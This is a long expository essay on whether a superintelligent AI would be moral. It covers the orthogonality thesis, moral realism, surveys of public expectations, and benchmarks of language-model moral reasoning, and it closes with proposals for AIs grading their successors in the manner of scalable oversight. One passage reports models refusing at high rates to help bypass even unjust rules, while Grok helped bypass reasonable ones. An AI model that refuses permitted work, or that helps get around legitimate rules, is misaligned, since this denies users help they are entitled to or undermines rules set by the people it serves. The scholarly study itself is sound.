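The disagreement depends largely on whether a superintelligence would have one fixed final goal. People can judge one goal by another. A man who wants to be rich and to be a good father may decide he has been working too much. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have no other goal to judge that one by. Müller and Cannon have people in mind, while Häggström is thinking of the paperclip maximiser. Nobody knows which a real superintelligence would resemble more.

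Häggström mentions a possibility between the two, which Armstrong suggested to him. A superintelligence's goals might change as it reflected until they became stable, and only a few sets of goals might be stable. Designers then couldn't give it any lasting goal they chose, but they could try to start it with goals close to one of the better stable sets.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why arguments about rationality don't easily settle the matter. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Parfit thought the man was irrational, even though he has made no mistake about the facts and his preferences can be consistent.

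If Parfit was right, a perfectly rational mind would care about some things and not others. But we would then need a reason to expect a superintelligence to be rational in this sense, and not just good at logic, prediction and planning. A machine could be excellent at all three and still be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, like the man in Parfit's example.

### If moral truths motivate

The second argument Dung examines comes from Häggström, who doesn't himself think that its premises are likely to be true together:

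1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

Some of these premises are popular among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who work on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were more divided on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% against. If views on the two were unrelated, about 27% would accept or lean towards both realism and internalism. The true figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

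Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that a mind will start to care once it has studied enough ethics. By definition, no bachelor is married, but bachelors can still get married, and we then stop calling them bachelors. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will say that it never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

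The reply also bears on Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people. If internalism is true and intelligence doesn't guarantee the right motives, a mind could surpass us at science and planning without making any moral judgements. It might still tell us which acts are wrong, as the blind woman can tell us which tomatoes are red. An internalist would say that we knew something the machine didn't, even if its answers were right more often than ours.

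Häggström admits that his position would be in trouble if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and any mind that discovers them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The last condition is stronger than ordinary internalism, which allows that some other motive might outweigh the moral one. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out. He also notes that his argument about the paperclip maximiser is slightly circular. When a biologist asked him why the machine couldn't come to see that another goal was worthier, he replied that a machine that did so had never been a true paperclip maximiser. This reply assumes that a mind can have a final goal that no moral insight would change, which is the point in dispute.

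A superintelligence that came to care about morality might care about several things that conflict. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argues that there is a realistic possibility that conflicts between its goals would leave it unable to act. Suppose it concluded that it must prevent suffering and must never override anyone's choices, but found no way to weigh one against the other. It might then be unable to decide whether to stop a man from beating his dog.

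Corabi draws no firm conclusion. If the machine could see that doing nothing would serve neither goal, it would have a reason to adopt a rule for breaking ties, as people often do. But if it thought that choosing the rule was itself a moral question, it could get stuck on that choice too. Such a machine might understand morality very well, and this might be part of what kept it from acting.

### Whether one must feel pain to know that it is bad

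Victor doesn't care about the dog, but he knows what it is like to be kicked, which a machine might not. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a mind would have conscious experiences. In a passage Müller and Cannon quote, he says this might matter greatly for some moral questions.

Someone who thinks that it matters could argue as follows:

1. Cruelty is wrong largely because pain is bad.
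2. Nobody can fully know that pain is bad without knowing what pain feels like.
3. Nobody can know what pain feels like without having felt it.
4. So a mind that has never felt pain can't fully know why cruelty is wrong.

The third step resembles an argument by Frank Jackson. He imagined a scientist, Mary, who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, which is what red looks like. A superintelligence might likewise know everything about nerves without knowing what a burn feels like. Some philosophers reply that Mary learns no new fact and gains only a new ability, such as picturing red.

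The second step is easier to doubt. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. A woman with this condition can learn from others that burns hurt, that a burn is usually worse than a graze, and that people will give up a great deal to avoid being burned. She can know as well as anyone that it is wrong to burn a child. A superintelligence could learn in the same way from far more people than she will meet, including some who have had both kidney stones and broken bones and can say which was worse. Like humans, it would know less about the pain of fish, which can't describe it.

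Learning from testimony works only if the testimony is true. According to the debunking argument, natural selection would have led people to call pain bad whether or not it was. Some philosophers answer that we don't need to rely on an evolved opinion about pain, because anyone in severe pain can tell directly that it is bad. A mind that had never felt pain couldn't check this for itself, no matter how many people told it so.

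Another reply is that AIs that have experiences could do the reflecting. A superintelligence might be conscious itself, or it might consult brain emulations that remember being burned. If everyone told it that pain was the most important thing it was missing, it might try to find out what they meant. People would struggle to confirm that it had succeeded, because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. Creating minds and making them suffer in order to study cruelty could also itself be cruel, although a brief, mild pain might be enough.

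Experience wouldn't guarantee that the machine cared about anyone else's pain. A torturer may know exactly what his victim feels and not care. If Prinz is right that moral feelings such as guilt and anger are part of moral judgement, a mind without them could at best predict our moral judgements. But if feelings mainly help people notice things, as May argues, such a mind might notice the same things in some other way.

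### What people expect of intelligent machines

Most people who use AI have never heard of the orthogonality thesis, but they may have assumptions about whether a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Myers and Everett (2026) tested for these assumptions in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* In a pilot study, 331 people in the UK read either that experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence or that experts expected it never to come close. They then rated how moral AI would be in the near future, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Those who read that AI would surpass human intelligence gave an average rating of 3.20, and the others gave 2.57. Both groups expected AI to be less moral than a person.

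The optimists might have assumed that better technology would be better in every way. So the researchers tried to isolate the effect of intelligence in further studies, nine in all, with nearly 4,000 participants. In several of them, participants rated the morality of an AI called OmegaAI, then read that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent, and rated it again. In one version, where the AI was much like ChatGPT, the average rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46. Other participants rated a man called Tom before and after he took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent. They also expected him to become more moral, but the effect was larger for the AI.

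A more intelligent machine may well know more about morality, so higher ratings aren't necessarily a mistake. Myers and Everett therefore asked separate questions about moral ability and moral motivation. The ability questions covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. The motivation questions covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were.

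In a study of 362 people, participants expected greater intelligence to increase both ability and the motivation to act morally. It raised their ratings of ability more than their ratings of motivation, and the increase in ability was about the same for the machine, OmegaAI, as for Tom. But their ratings of motivation rose much more for OmegaAI (a standardised effect of 1.07) than for Tom (0.56). Another 365 people, asked directly how much the breakthrough would change each quality, also expected the machine to become more motivated to act morally.

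The same 365 people expected the machine to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Those who expected a larger increase in its moral motivation also tended to expect it to be more trustworthy and less dangerous. Across the nine studies, however, more intelligence sometimes made AI seem more dangerous, sometimes made it seem less dangerous, and sometimes made no difference.

The participants were British and read short descriptions of imaginary machines. They might respond differently to a machine they had used for a year. Some may have assumed that the developers would give OmegaAI good values, though the descriptions said only that its intelligence had increased. Myers and Everett don't claim that the orthogonality thesis is proven, or that popular opinion could refute it.

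They do think the assumption is risky. They cite evidence that more capable AI systems today tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to companies' efforts to train them to behave well. If people come to believe that good behaviour follows from intelligence alone, they may stop insisting on the training that produces it.

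## What tests of present AI models show about moral understanding

Myers and Everett asked people what they expected of an imaginary machine. Researchers can also ask existing language models moral questions and study the answers.

Suppose Ruth's mother has dementia and keeps asking where her husband is. He died six years ago, and whenever Ruth tells her so, she grieves as if hearing it for the first time. Ruth asks a chatbot whether it would be all right to say he is at work, and it replies that a gentle untruth would be kinder. Many people would call this a good answer, but it is harder to tell whether the chatbot gave it for a good reason.

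### Good answers and good reasons

In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguished *moral performance*, which is giving morally fitting answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. The chatbot would show competence if it answered as it did because Ruth's mother can't remember the truth and is hurt each time she hears it. It would show only performance if it were repeating what people usually say on forums for carers.

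According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. A tired speaker can know the grammar and still make a mistake. With language models, people usually worry about the reverse, that the models perform well without having the competence.

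Haas's co-author Joshua May, whose work on moral judgement appeared earlier, explained their paper to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where he teaches. Before a hospital lets a model decide who gets an organ transplant, it needs some assurance that the model will keep giving good answers in cases nobody has checked. Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence of that.

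Testing for moral competence is difficult, partly because models' training data include the moral questions that psychologists and philosophers wrote for people, along with commentary on the answers. A model may therefore be reproducing a pattern from that data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. They recommend new questions that would mislead a model relying on resemblance to familiar ones. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

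The answers to moral questions also depend on many details at once. Lying to your husband is usually wrong, but not if you are planning his surprise party, and it doesn't matter whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues want researchers to write many versions of each question, changing some details that matter and some that don't. In Ruth's case, the answer might change if her mother could remember the news, but it shouldn't change if Ruth is wearing a green cardigan.

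The remaining difficulty is that moral norms vary between cultures, so Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may have to develop tests for different cultures. A related problem, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, is that one model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks. If Ruth's brother told the same chatbot that he valued honesty above everything, it might advise him to tell their mother the truth.

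May doesn't believe that current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Under a more demanding definition, competence requires motivation and concern for others, so Victor, the indifferent professor of ethics, lacks it too, however good his reasons are.

### What people prefer

Some studies have asked people whether an AI's or a human's moral reasoning seems better. Aharoni and colleagues tested GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), and Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with ordinary Americans and with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. May told UAB Reporter that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, including that in The Ethicist. Some researchers have concluded that models have moral expertise,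 but May thinks plausible advice is not enough to prove it.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided the comparison into parts. They gave twelve moral cases from earlier studies to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to 22 members of the public. Then 590 other people read pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. For each pair, they chose the answer that was better at each of five tasks:

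- picking out the morally important features of the case
- judging how important each feature was
- explaining why the features mattered
- reaching a clear overall conclusion
- noticing what further information would help

The researchers turned these choices into a score, β, for each model. The human answers had a score of 0, and the estimated chance that a reader would prefer the model's answer to the human one was

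1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

A score of 0 means that readers are equally likely to prefer the model's answer or the human one. GPT-4o's highest score was 0.33, for picking out important features, so readers would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. GPT-4o did significantly better than the human answers on four of the five tasks, and no model did significantly worse on any. The human answers were a fairly strong comparison, because the researchers had chosen the best one for each case.

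But readers may have been responding to the style of the writing, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest having a model rewrite the human answers so that all the answers sound alike. The philosopher Seth Lazar, one of the co-authors, has since become more sceptical of such ratings, and writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that length and style often sway people's choices. Ruth might prefer a chatbot's four sympathetic paragraphs to her brother's text message even if her brother had noticed something about their mother that the chatbot had missed. The models may still have reasoned well, but readers' preferences are a poor way to find out.

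### Picking out what matters

In summarizing her situation, Ruth mentioned the dementia, the death and the repeated grief, and left out irrelevant details such as what her mother had for lunch. She did part of the moral thinking by choosing these facts before the chatbot received her question.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that tested AI models on moral questions. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with supposedly correct answers. Only 33 asked the model to justify its verdict, only three tested whether it could tell when it needed to know more, and only one gave it a raw stream of information and left it to find what was morally relevant. A model could therefore do well on most of these tests by predicting what people would say, as the AI model Delphi did.

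Kilov and colleagues tried to make the task more realistic in a second experiment. They wrote twelve new cases that the models couldn't have seen in training, removed words that gave away the moral issue, added irrelevant details, and recruited professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at picking out the important features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35, which means readers would prefer its answer about 41% of the time, compared with about 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek's model. The models were still about as good as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

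The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. This fits Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that training in philosophy didn't protect against order effects. However, the readers here weren't philosophers and may not have recognised expert reasoning.

It isn't clear why the models did worse. The new cases differed from the old ones in several ways, and most of the readers lived in Britain, while most in the first experiment lived in North America. Lazar now considers twelve cases far too few. He and his colleagues have since selected 1,000 from more than 4,000 that a program generated. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, first as written and then with distractions added, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat transcript. The models listed largely the same features both times. The distractions did badly confuse a very small model, with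 half a billion parameters, so they can have an effect.

Comparing a model's lists with each other avoids the need for an answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) explains that there are no agreed correct answers, and that using one model to grade another would be like letting students mark each other's homework. But a stable list can still be a bad one. A model that always overlooked what Ruth's mother had wanted before she became ill would pass, because its lists would omit this both with and without the distractions. Lazar accepts that the result may mean either that models have mastered this skill or that the test is too easy.

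A model can also notice the right features of a case and still reach an unsound verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites another study from the same year in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. If Ruth mentioned that she had just watched a sad film, a model might list the same features of her case but weigh them differently.

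Even a long written case leaves out most of what a person at the mother's bedside would see and hear. Lazar's group has started testing models on 190 first-person video clips. It has no human results for comparison, and Lazar says the group can't yet draw definite conclusions.

### Grading the reasoning

Chiu and colleagues wanted to grade how models reach a moral conclusion instead of the conclusion itself. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), they recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write more than 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (essential to a good answer) to −3 (badly damaging to it).

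For Ruth's question, an expert might give +3 to considering her mother's repeated grief, +2 to asking what her mother would have wanted before her illness, and −3 to suggesting that Ruth secretly sedate her. An answer that met both positive criteria and avoided the negative one would get all 8 points. An answer that left out only her mother's earlier wishes would get 6, or 75%.

Chiu and colleagues tested fourteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They focused on the reasoning each model wrote before its final answer, and used another AI model to check that reasoning against the criteria. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing moral considerations against each other. This may exaggerate the difference, because a model can satisfy "does not suggest sedation" by never mentioning sedation, but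 has to write something to show how it weighed honesty against kindness. For commercial models, the researchers often had only a summary of the reasoning, so some steps that seemed to be missing may have been in the full version.

Models that did better on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge didn't do noticeably better on *MOREBENCH*, a test of moral reasoning. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, too small to mean much with only fourteen models. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one. Chiu and colleagues suspect this is because small models have to write out steps that large ones can take without writing them down. When they adjusted the scores to penalise long reasoning, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared, but the scores still didn't track general ability.

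The marking criteria don't favour particular conclusions. In thirty of the dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for each of two opposite choices, and the two sets of arguments received almost the same average score. This makes the test fair to people who disagree, but it also means that two models could both get full marks even if one told Ruth to lie and the other told her not to.

Zhu and Lazar thought these results made models look worse than they are, because the philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays. They asked models to write criteria too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and had an AI judge check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' lists. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released in 2026.

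| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list (%) | Score for the model's essay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The bottom four models are small and older, yet their lists were almost as good as those of the best models. Either it takes little intelligence to know which considerations might matter in a dilemma, or the test is too easy to show the difference. Essay scores differ more, by about ten to eighteen points. Zhu and Lazar say that the lists test knowledge, whereas the essays also require organising that knowledge into an argument. Greater capability may help more with organising knowledge than with having it, although the newer models were also trained differently.

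Zhu and Lazar also found that eleven models together made 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, and missed 2,542 of the philosophers' points. These counts call for some caution because GPT-5.4, the model with the most favourable result, helped decide which points counted as missing. As Zhu and Lazar note, more points don't necessarily make better reasoning.

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule that criteria should be general enough to apply to different good answers. After they rewrote these criteria, the models' essay scores rose by an average of 18 points, so much of the models' apparent weakness came from the marking scheme.

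*Position* (2026) argues that the field still neglects whether models can work out what their values require in practice. Researchers have learned much more about which values models hold. A chatbot that ranks honesty and kindness exactly as Ruth does could still fail to see that when her mother asks "Where is he?", she sometimes means "I'm frightened", and that holding her hand might answer her without a lie.

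### When the wording changes the answer

Models sometimes change their moral judgements when someone relabels the options, which wouldn't change the mind of a person who understood Ruth's problem. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that just replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could strongly affect models' judgements. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models agree with people were untenable, because the way researchers had presented the options had distorted the results.

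The format of a question can matter as much as the labels. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. MINT Lab's overview *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study of twenty models and 1,730 dilemmas in which both choices were defensible. The strongest models gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a dilemma only 60–80% of the time.

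Suppose a chatbot recommends telling Ruth's mother the truth 80% of the time when that option is labelled (A), but 40% of the time when it is labelled (B). A researcher who used only the first version would report that the chatbot strongly favours honesty, while one who used only the second would report that it leans towards the kind lie. The average, 60%, may be a fairer estimate of its leaning, but many of its answers still depended on the labels.

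Instability like this is good evidence that a single answer doesn't reveal a settled moral view, but weaker evidence that the model understands nothing. The order of the trolley cases affected professional philosophers' judgments too, and few people would conclude that the philosophers don't understand the cases. Chomsky's distinction allows for this, since a speaker who makes slips can still know the language. A model could likewise understand Ruth's situation well but have a habit from training of choosing whatever is labelled (A).

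Still, order effects in people have a recognisable moral element. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man has a reason to reconsider pulling the switch, whereas relabelling a lie as option (B) gives no one a reason to reconsider it. And if labels, wording and format can each change a model's verdict, it is harder to believe that the mother's grief produced it.

Nor would stability prove competence. A machine that always answered "tell the truth" would never waver, and wouldn't need to read the question.

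Lazar asks how to judge a model whose answers to the same question vary, but which gives one answer in a clear majority of many attempts. We might call it incompetent because it wavers, or treat the majority answer as its real view. He expects that taking many samples will soon yield a fairly coherent moral agent, even while single answers still vary a lot. A user, however, would probably ask only once, and so might get an answer that differs from the majority.

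### Values that fit together

A model's stated values may also be a poor guide to how it judges concrete cases. MINT Lab's overview describes a study that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. Among people, abstract values accounted for 17–38% of the variation in judgements about cases, compared with 1–10% for the models. A model might strongly endorse caring for the vulnerable but show little sign of this when judging someone like Ruth. Both models are old, and the human figures are not high either.

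Lazar and two colleagues had newer models choose between pairs of statements. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that became steadily better or worse. For example, a ladder might start with a charity saving one patient and end with it saving a thousand. When comparing versions, the models matched the intended order about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared every version with thirty unrelated statements, twenty times each. A model that prefers saving a hundred patients to saving ten should also choose the hundred over, say, a new museum at least as often as it chooses the ten.

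The best models scored only 70–80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They were more coherent on subjects close to their training than on unfamiliar ones. Lazar suspects that training produces a consistent character only for familiar questions, and that on other questions the model reverts to the mix of outlooks it learned from human writing. He hasn't yet tested this explanation.

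*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes testing the structure of a model's values instead of comparing its answers with people's. One attraction is that human judgement isn't the limit in such tests. But values can be perfectly coherent and still mistaken, as the comparison of totalism with critical-level theories showed.

Training can also keep a model from acting on what it may understand. Lazar and other colleagues asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule was reasonable, while Grok often helped in both cases. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the difference. Lazar attributes the refusals to how developers train models to behave, not to a limit on what the models can understand.

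### How far the results extend

Lazar writes that the idea of an AI system with any moral competence was fanciful until about the middle of 2022. He now thinks the best models probably reason about morality better than the median person, at least about written cases. This supports the premise that a more capable mind would be better at moral reasoning, but the support is limited because, as Myers and Everett pointed out, much of the improvement may come from companies training their models to behave well.

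The results also bear on whether a mind needs feelings to understand morality. If a model that feels nothing can pick out what matters in Ruth's case as well as people can, feelings may not be necessary for that. Lazar asks whether such a model would be a counterexample to theories like Prinz's, which hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. Prinz could reply that the model learned from people who did have feelings, as the blind woman in Michael Smith's example learned to call tomatoes red. Lazar adds that such theories might even gain support if a model's moral judgements turned out to rely on internal states that work like emotions.

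None of the tests could show that a model had gone beyond human moral knowledge. A model that included every point the philosophers made would only have matched them. The thousands of extra points Zhu and Lazar counted might include something new, but someone would have to judge whether they matter. That becomes harder the further a model's ability exceeds the judge's.

Because people reasonably disagree about morality, Lazar tests only whether a model's answers are well reasoned and within the range that society can accept, not whether they are true. That range includes some unattractive views, such as that we owe other people nothing except to leave them alone. Lazar thinks such a view is tolerable in a neighbour but wonders whether we should hold a superintelligence to a higher standard. He would still prefer a superintelligence that limits itself to acts it can justify to people with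 different values, as a liberal state should, over one committed to a single demanding account of what is right. Bostrom's moral rightness proposal calls for the second kind, and no existing test could show its designers whether it was committed to the right account.

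## How people could recognise moral judgement better than their own

If a superintelligence understood morality better than people do, it would sometimes disagree with them. They would then have to decide whether it had discovered something or made a mistake.

Suppose Ines, a justice minister, asks a highly capable AI to help her plan a prison. The AI advises against building it. In its view, imprisoning people as punishment is gravely wrong, just as flogging them was, and the state may confine only people who would otherwise hurt someone. Almost everyone Ines knows accepts prison, and many of them think sentences are too short.

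If the AI had designed an unusual bridge, engineers could test the design by loading a model until it broke. Ines can close a prison and count the burglaries that follow, but she can't learn from the count whether it was wrong to imprison the burglars.

### What could count as evidence

She can still look for signs that the AI is right or wrong:

| What Ines could check | Evidence of a discovery | Evidence of a mistake |
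|---|---|---|
| Its predictions | A town stops using prison, and crime stays as low as the AI forecast. | Crime rises far above the forecast. |
| Its premises | The argument starts from things Ines already believes, such as that punishment shouldn't harm a prisoner's children. | The argument needs a premise that only the AI finds plausible. |
| Other cases | The same principle explains why flogging and debtors' prisons were wrong. | The same principle implies that parents may never send a child to her room. |
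| Wording | The verdict stays the same however she describes the prison. | The AI approves of the prison when she calls it a "secure residence". |
| Origin | Most of the writing the AI learned from accepts prison. | The developers rewarded the AI for sounding lenient. |
| Later opinion | People who study the argument on their own come to accept it. | People accept it only after long conversations with the AI. |

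These checks expose mistakes better than they confirm discoveries. An AI whose verdict changes with the wording of a question is unreliable, but a consistent one might be making the same mistake every time. Even lasting agreement among people would leave some doubt. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that we can learn how ethical opinion changes and where it settles without learning whether the settled opinion is right.

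A strange implication is also hard to interpret. Ines may think that the rule about sending children to their rooms refutes the AI's principle. But a slave-owner might have rejected abolition because it implied that he should pay the people who cut his sugar cane, which seemed just as absurd to him. On a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog and host Fin Moorhouse discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that people find weird could lock in something mediocre. If developers retrained Ines's AI whenever it condemned something popular, they would end up with an AI that agreed with them.

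Ines also has to consider how often accepted practices are gravely wrong. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 are, and the AI correctly judges 95% of the wrong practices and 95% of the acceptable ones. On average, it would condemn 9.5 of the 10 wrong practices and 49.5 of the 990 acceptable ones, so only about 16% of its condemnations would be correct. If its accuracy were 99.9%, about 91% of them would be correct.

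If she shares Bostrom's suspicion that people today are badly wrong about morality, she might suppose that 100 practices in 1,000 are gravely wrong. Then about 68% of the AI's condemnations would be correct even at 95% accuracy. But she can't measure its accuracy directly, because she would already need to know which practices are wrong. The two best-developed proposed solutions are meant to show that an AI reasons well, so that people can trust its conclusions.

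### AIs that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan in which each generation of AIs judges the next:

1. Human philosophers write tests and grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers prefer.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the AIs, until some of them are better philosophers than most of the people grading them.
3. These AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

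The plan assumes that a grader can recognise better philosophy than it can produce. This is plausible for people, because many readers can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher, though few could write what he wrote. AI researchers rely on a similar assumption in *scalable oversight*, which covers methods for supervising AIs whose work is too hard for people to check without help. Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates, so human philosophers should still be able to grade them.

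It is less clear how far above its own level a grader can recognise better work. A beginner at chess can tell that a grandmaster is better than a club player, but mostly because the grandmaster wins, and philosophers have no comparable way to settle who is better. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that graders might eventually reach a level where they can no longer recognise better work, but he would find it a bit surprising if the ability stopped abruptly, since graders seem to have it in other subjects as well as philosophy.

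It could also fade gradually without anyone noticing. If each round had a 5% chance of introducing a fault that later graders can't detect, such as a bias towards arguments that sound rigorous, the chance of getting through ten rounds without one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Moorhouse doubted on the podcast that repeated self-evaluation works well enough for the plan to succeed.

Grading reasoning separately from conclusions would be difficult too. Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to stay as neutral as they can, but he thinks a sufficiently wrong answer is itself a sign of bad reasoning. An AI that concludes the Earth is flat must have gone wrong somewhere. A philosopher grading the AI's argument about prison would have to decide whether its conclusion was wrong, like the claim that the Earth is flat, or only seemed absurd, as the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun once did. If she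 marked it down, the next generation of AIs would be a little less likely to say such things, whether or not they were true.

### Testing rules of reasoning on questions with known answers

The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it may be the most promising. It makes use of the fact that people can check an AI's answers in many other subjects:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions, another to simple theories, and a third to general principles over particular cases.
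2. They compare the AIs on questions with answers that people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put moral and philosophical questions to the AIs with the most accurate rules, and trust the answers. They might combine the answers of several AIs so that the quirks of one set of rules don't decide everything.

The plan assumes that the rules that work best when we can check the answers also work best when we can't. Some rules probably do work in both cases. For example, an AI that ignores evidence against its first guess will make bad forecasts, and it will probably also reason badly about the ethics of prison.

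Other rules that work in science might not work in ethics. Suppose the most accurate AI strongly prefers simple theories because these have done well in physics. When Ines asks it about prison, it might adopt the theory that only suffering matters and dismiss the idea that some criminals deserve to suffer, because a theory that includes desert is more complicated. Nature may be simple in ways that morality isn't. Bentham's Bulldog raises this difficulty himself, and adds that an AI might also need the right starting intuitions in ethics. Without them, it could predict eclipses perfectly and still see nothing wrong with torture.

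He replies that if this plan can't make AIs good at philosophy, it is hard to see how we could ever be sure they had found the right answers. That is a reason to prefer the plan to its rivals, but not a reason to think it will work.

The tests might also fail to show which of two superintelligences has better moral judgement. The two could follow different rules, answer almost every checkable question correctly, and still disagree about prison. Developers would then have to choose between the sets of rules on philosophical grounds.

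#### Whether philosophy is like science

Wei Dai doubts that the same AI methods will work equally well for science and philosophy. He argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods people use in the two don't look very similar.

The 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* contrasts doubts about automating philosophy with the views of Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford. According to the post, Williamson thinks philosophy is a science, like mathematics or computer science, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics, for example, may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophers make progress mainly through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, not through a few visionaries. If this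 is right, AIs that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, with many copies working on small parts of a problem at once.

The post leans towards Dai's view. A commenter pointed out that logicians have described what makes a proof valid, and that Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence. Both accounts have flaws, but philosophy has nothing close to them. Anyone who thinks philosophy is another science needs to explain why people understand it so much less well than the others.

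### The missing account of good philosophy

Dai thinks people need to make progress in *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. If they understood philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, they could check an AI's argument about prison in roughly the way they check a proof. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* makes the related claim that philosophy lacks the definitions needed to tell whether an attempt at it has succeeded.

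In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. Philosophy seems to work on a very wide range of questions, but extremely slowly. Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof, but in philosophy someone can always reply to the latest argument, and no fixed number of replies may be enough to settle the question.

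He compares this to a kind of computer, described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change an answer after printing it. The computer solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and stops changing it. But the user never knows whether the answer on the page is final. If Ines's AI worked like this, it might condemn prison now, approve of it a few months later, and condemn it again after ten years. Even if it were certain to reach the right answer eventually, she would have to decide about the building now.

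Dai also gives a reason to worry about training AIs on philosophers' judgements. He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- thinking of new ideas and arguments
- evaluating the ideas and arguments people already have
- changing, in the light of past arguments, how one does both of these

Developers might use examples to train an AI to evaluate arguments, then search for the arguments it rates most highly. But there are few examples of people having important new ideas, and nobody can observe how reading an argument changes a philosopher's mind. An AI trained only to evaluate arguments might judge those of 2026 well but never learn to see a question differently, as people did when they began to ask what punishment does to prisoners' families.

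#### Ways to proceed without one

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argues that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. At first he could think of only three ways this might happen, and other people later came up with the last two on this list:

- People solve the important philosophical problems themselves and program the answers into AI.
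- They solve metaphilosophy and program that in, so that AI can solve the other problems.
- AI learns to do philosophy from people, or runs simulations of people who do it.
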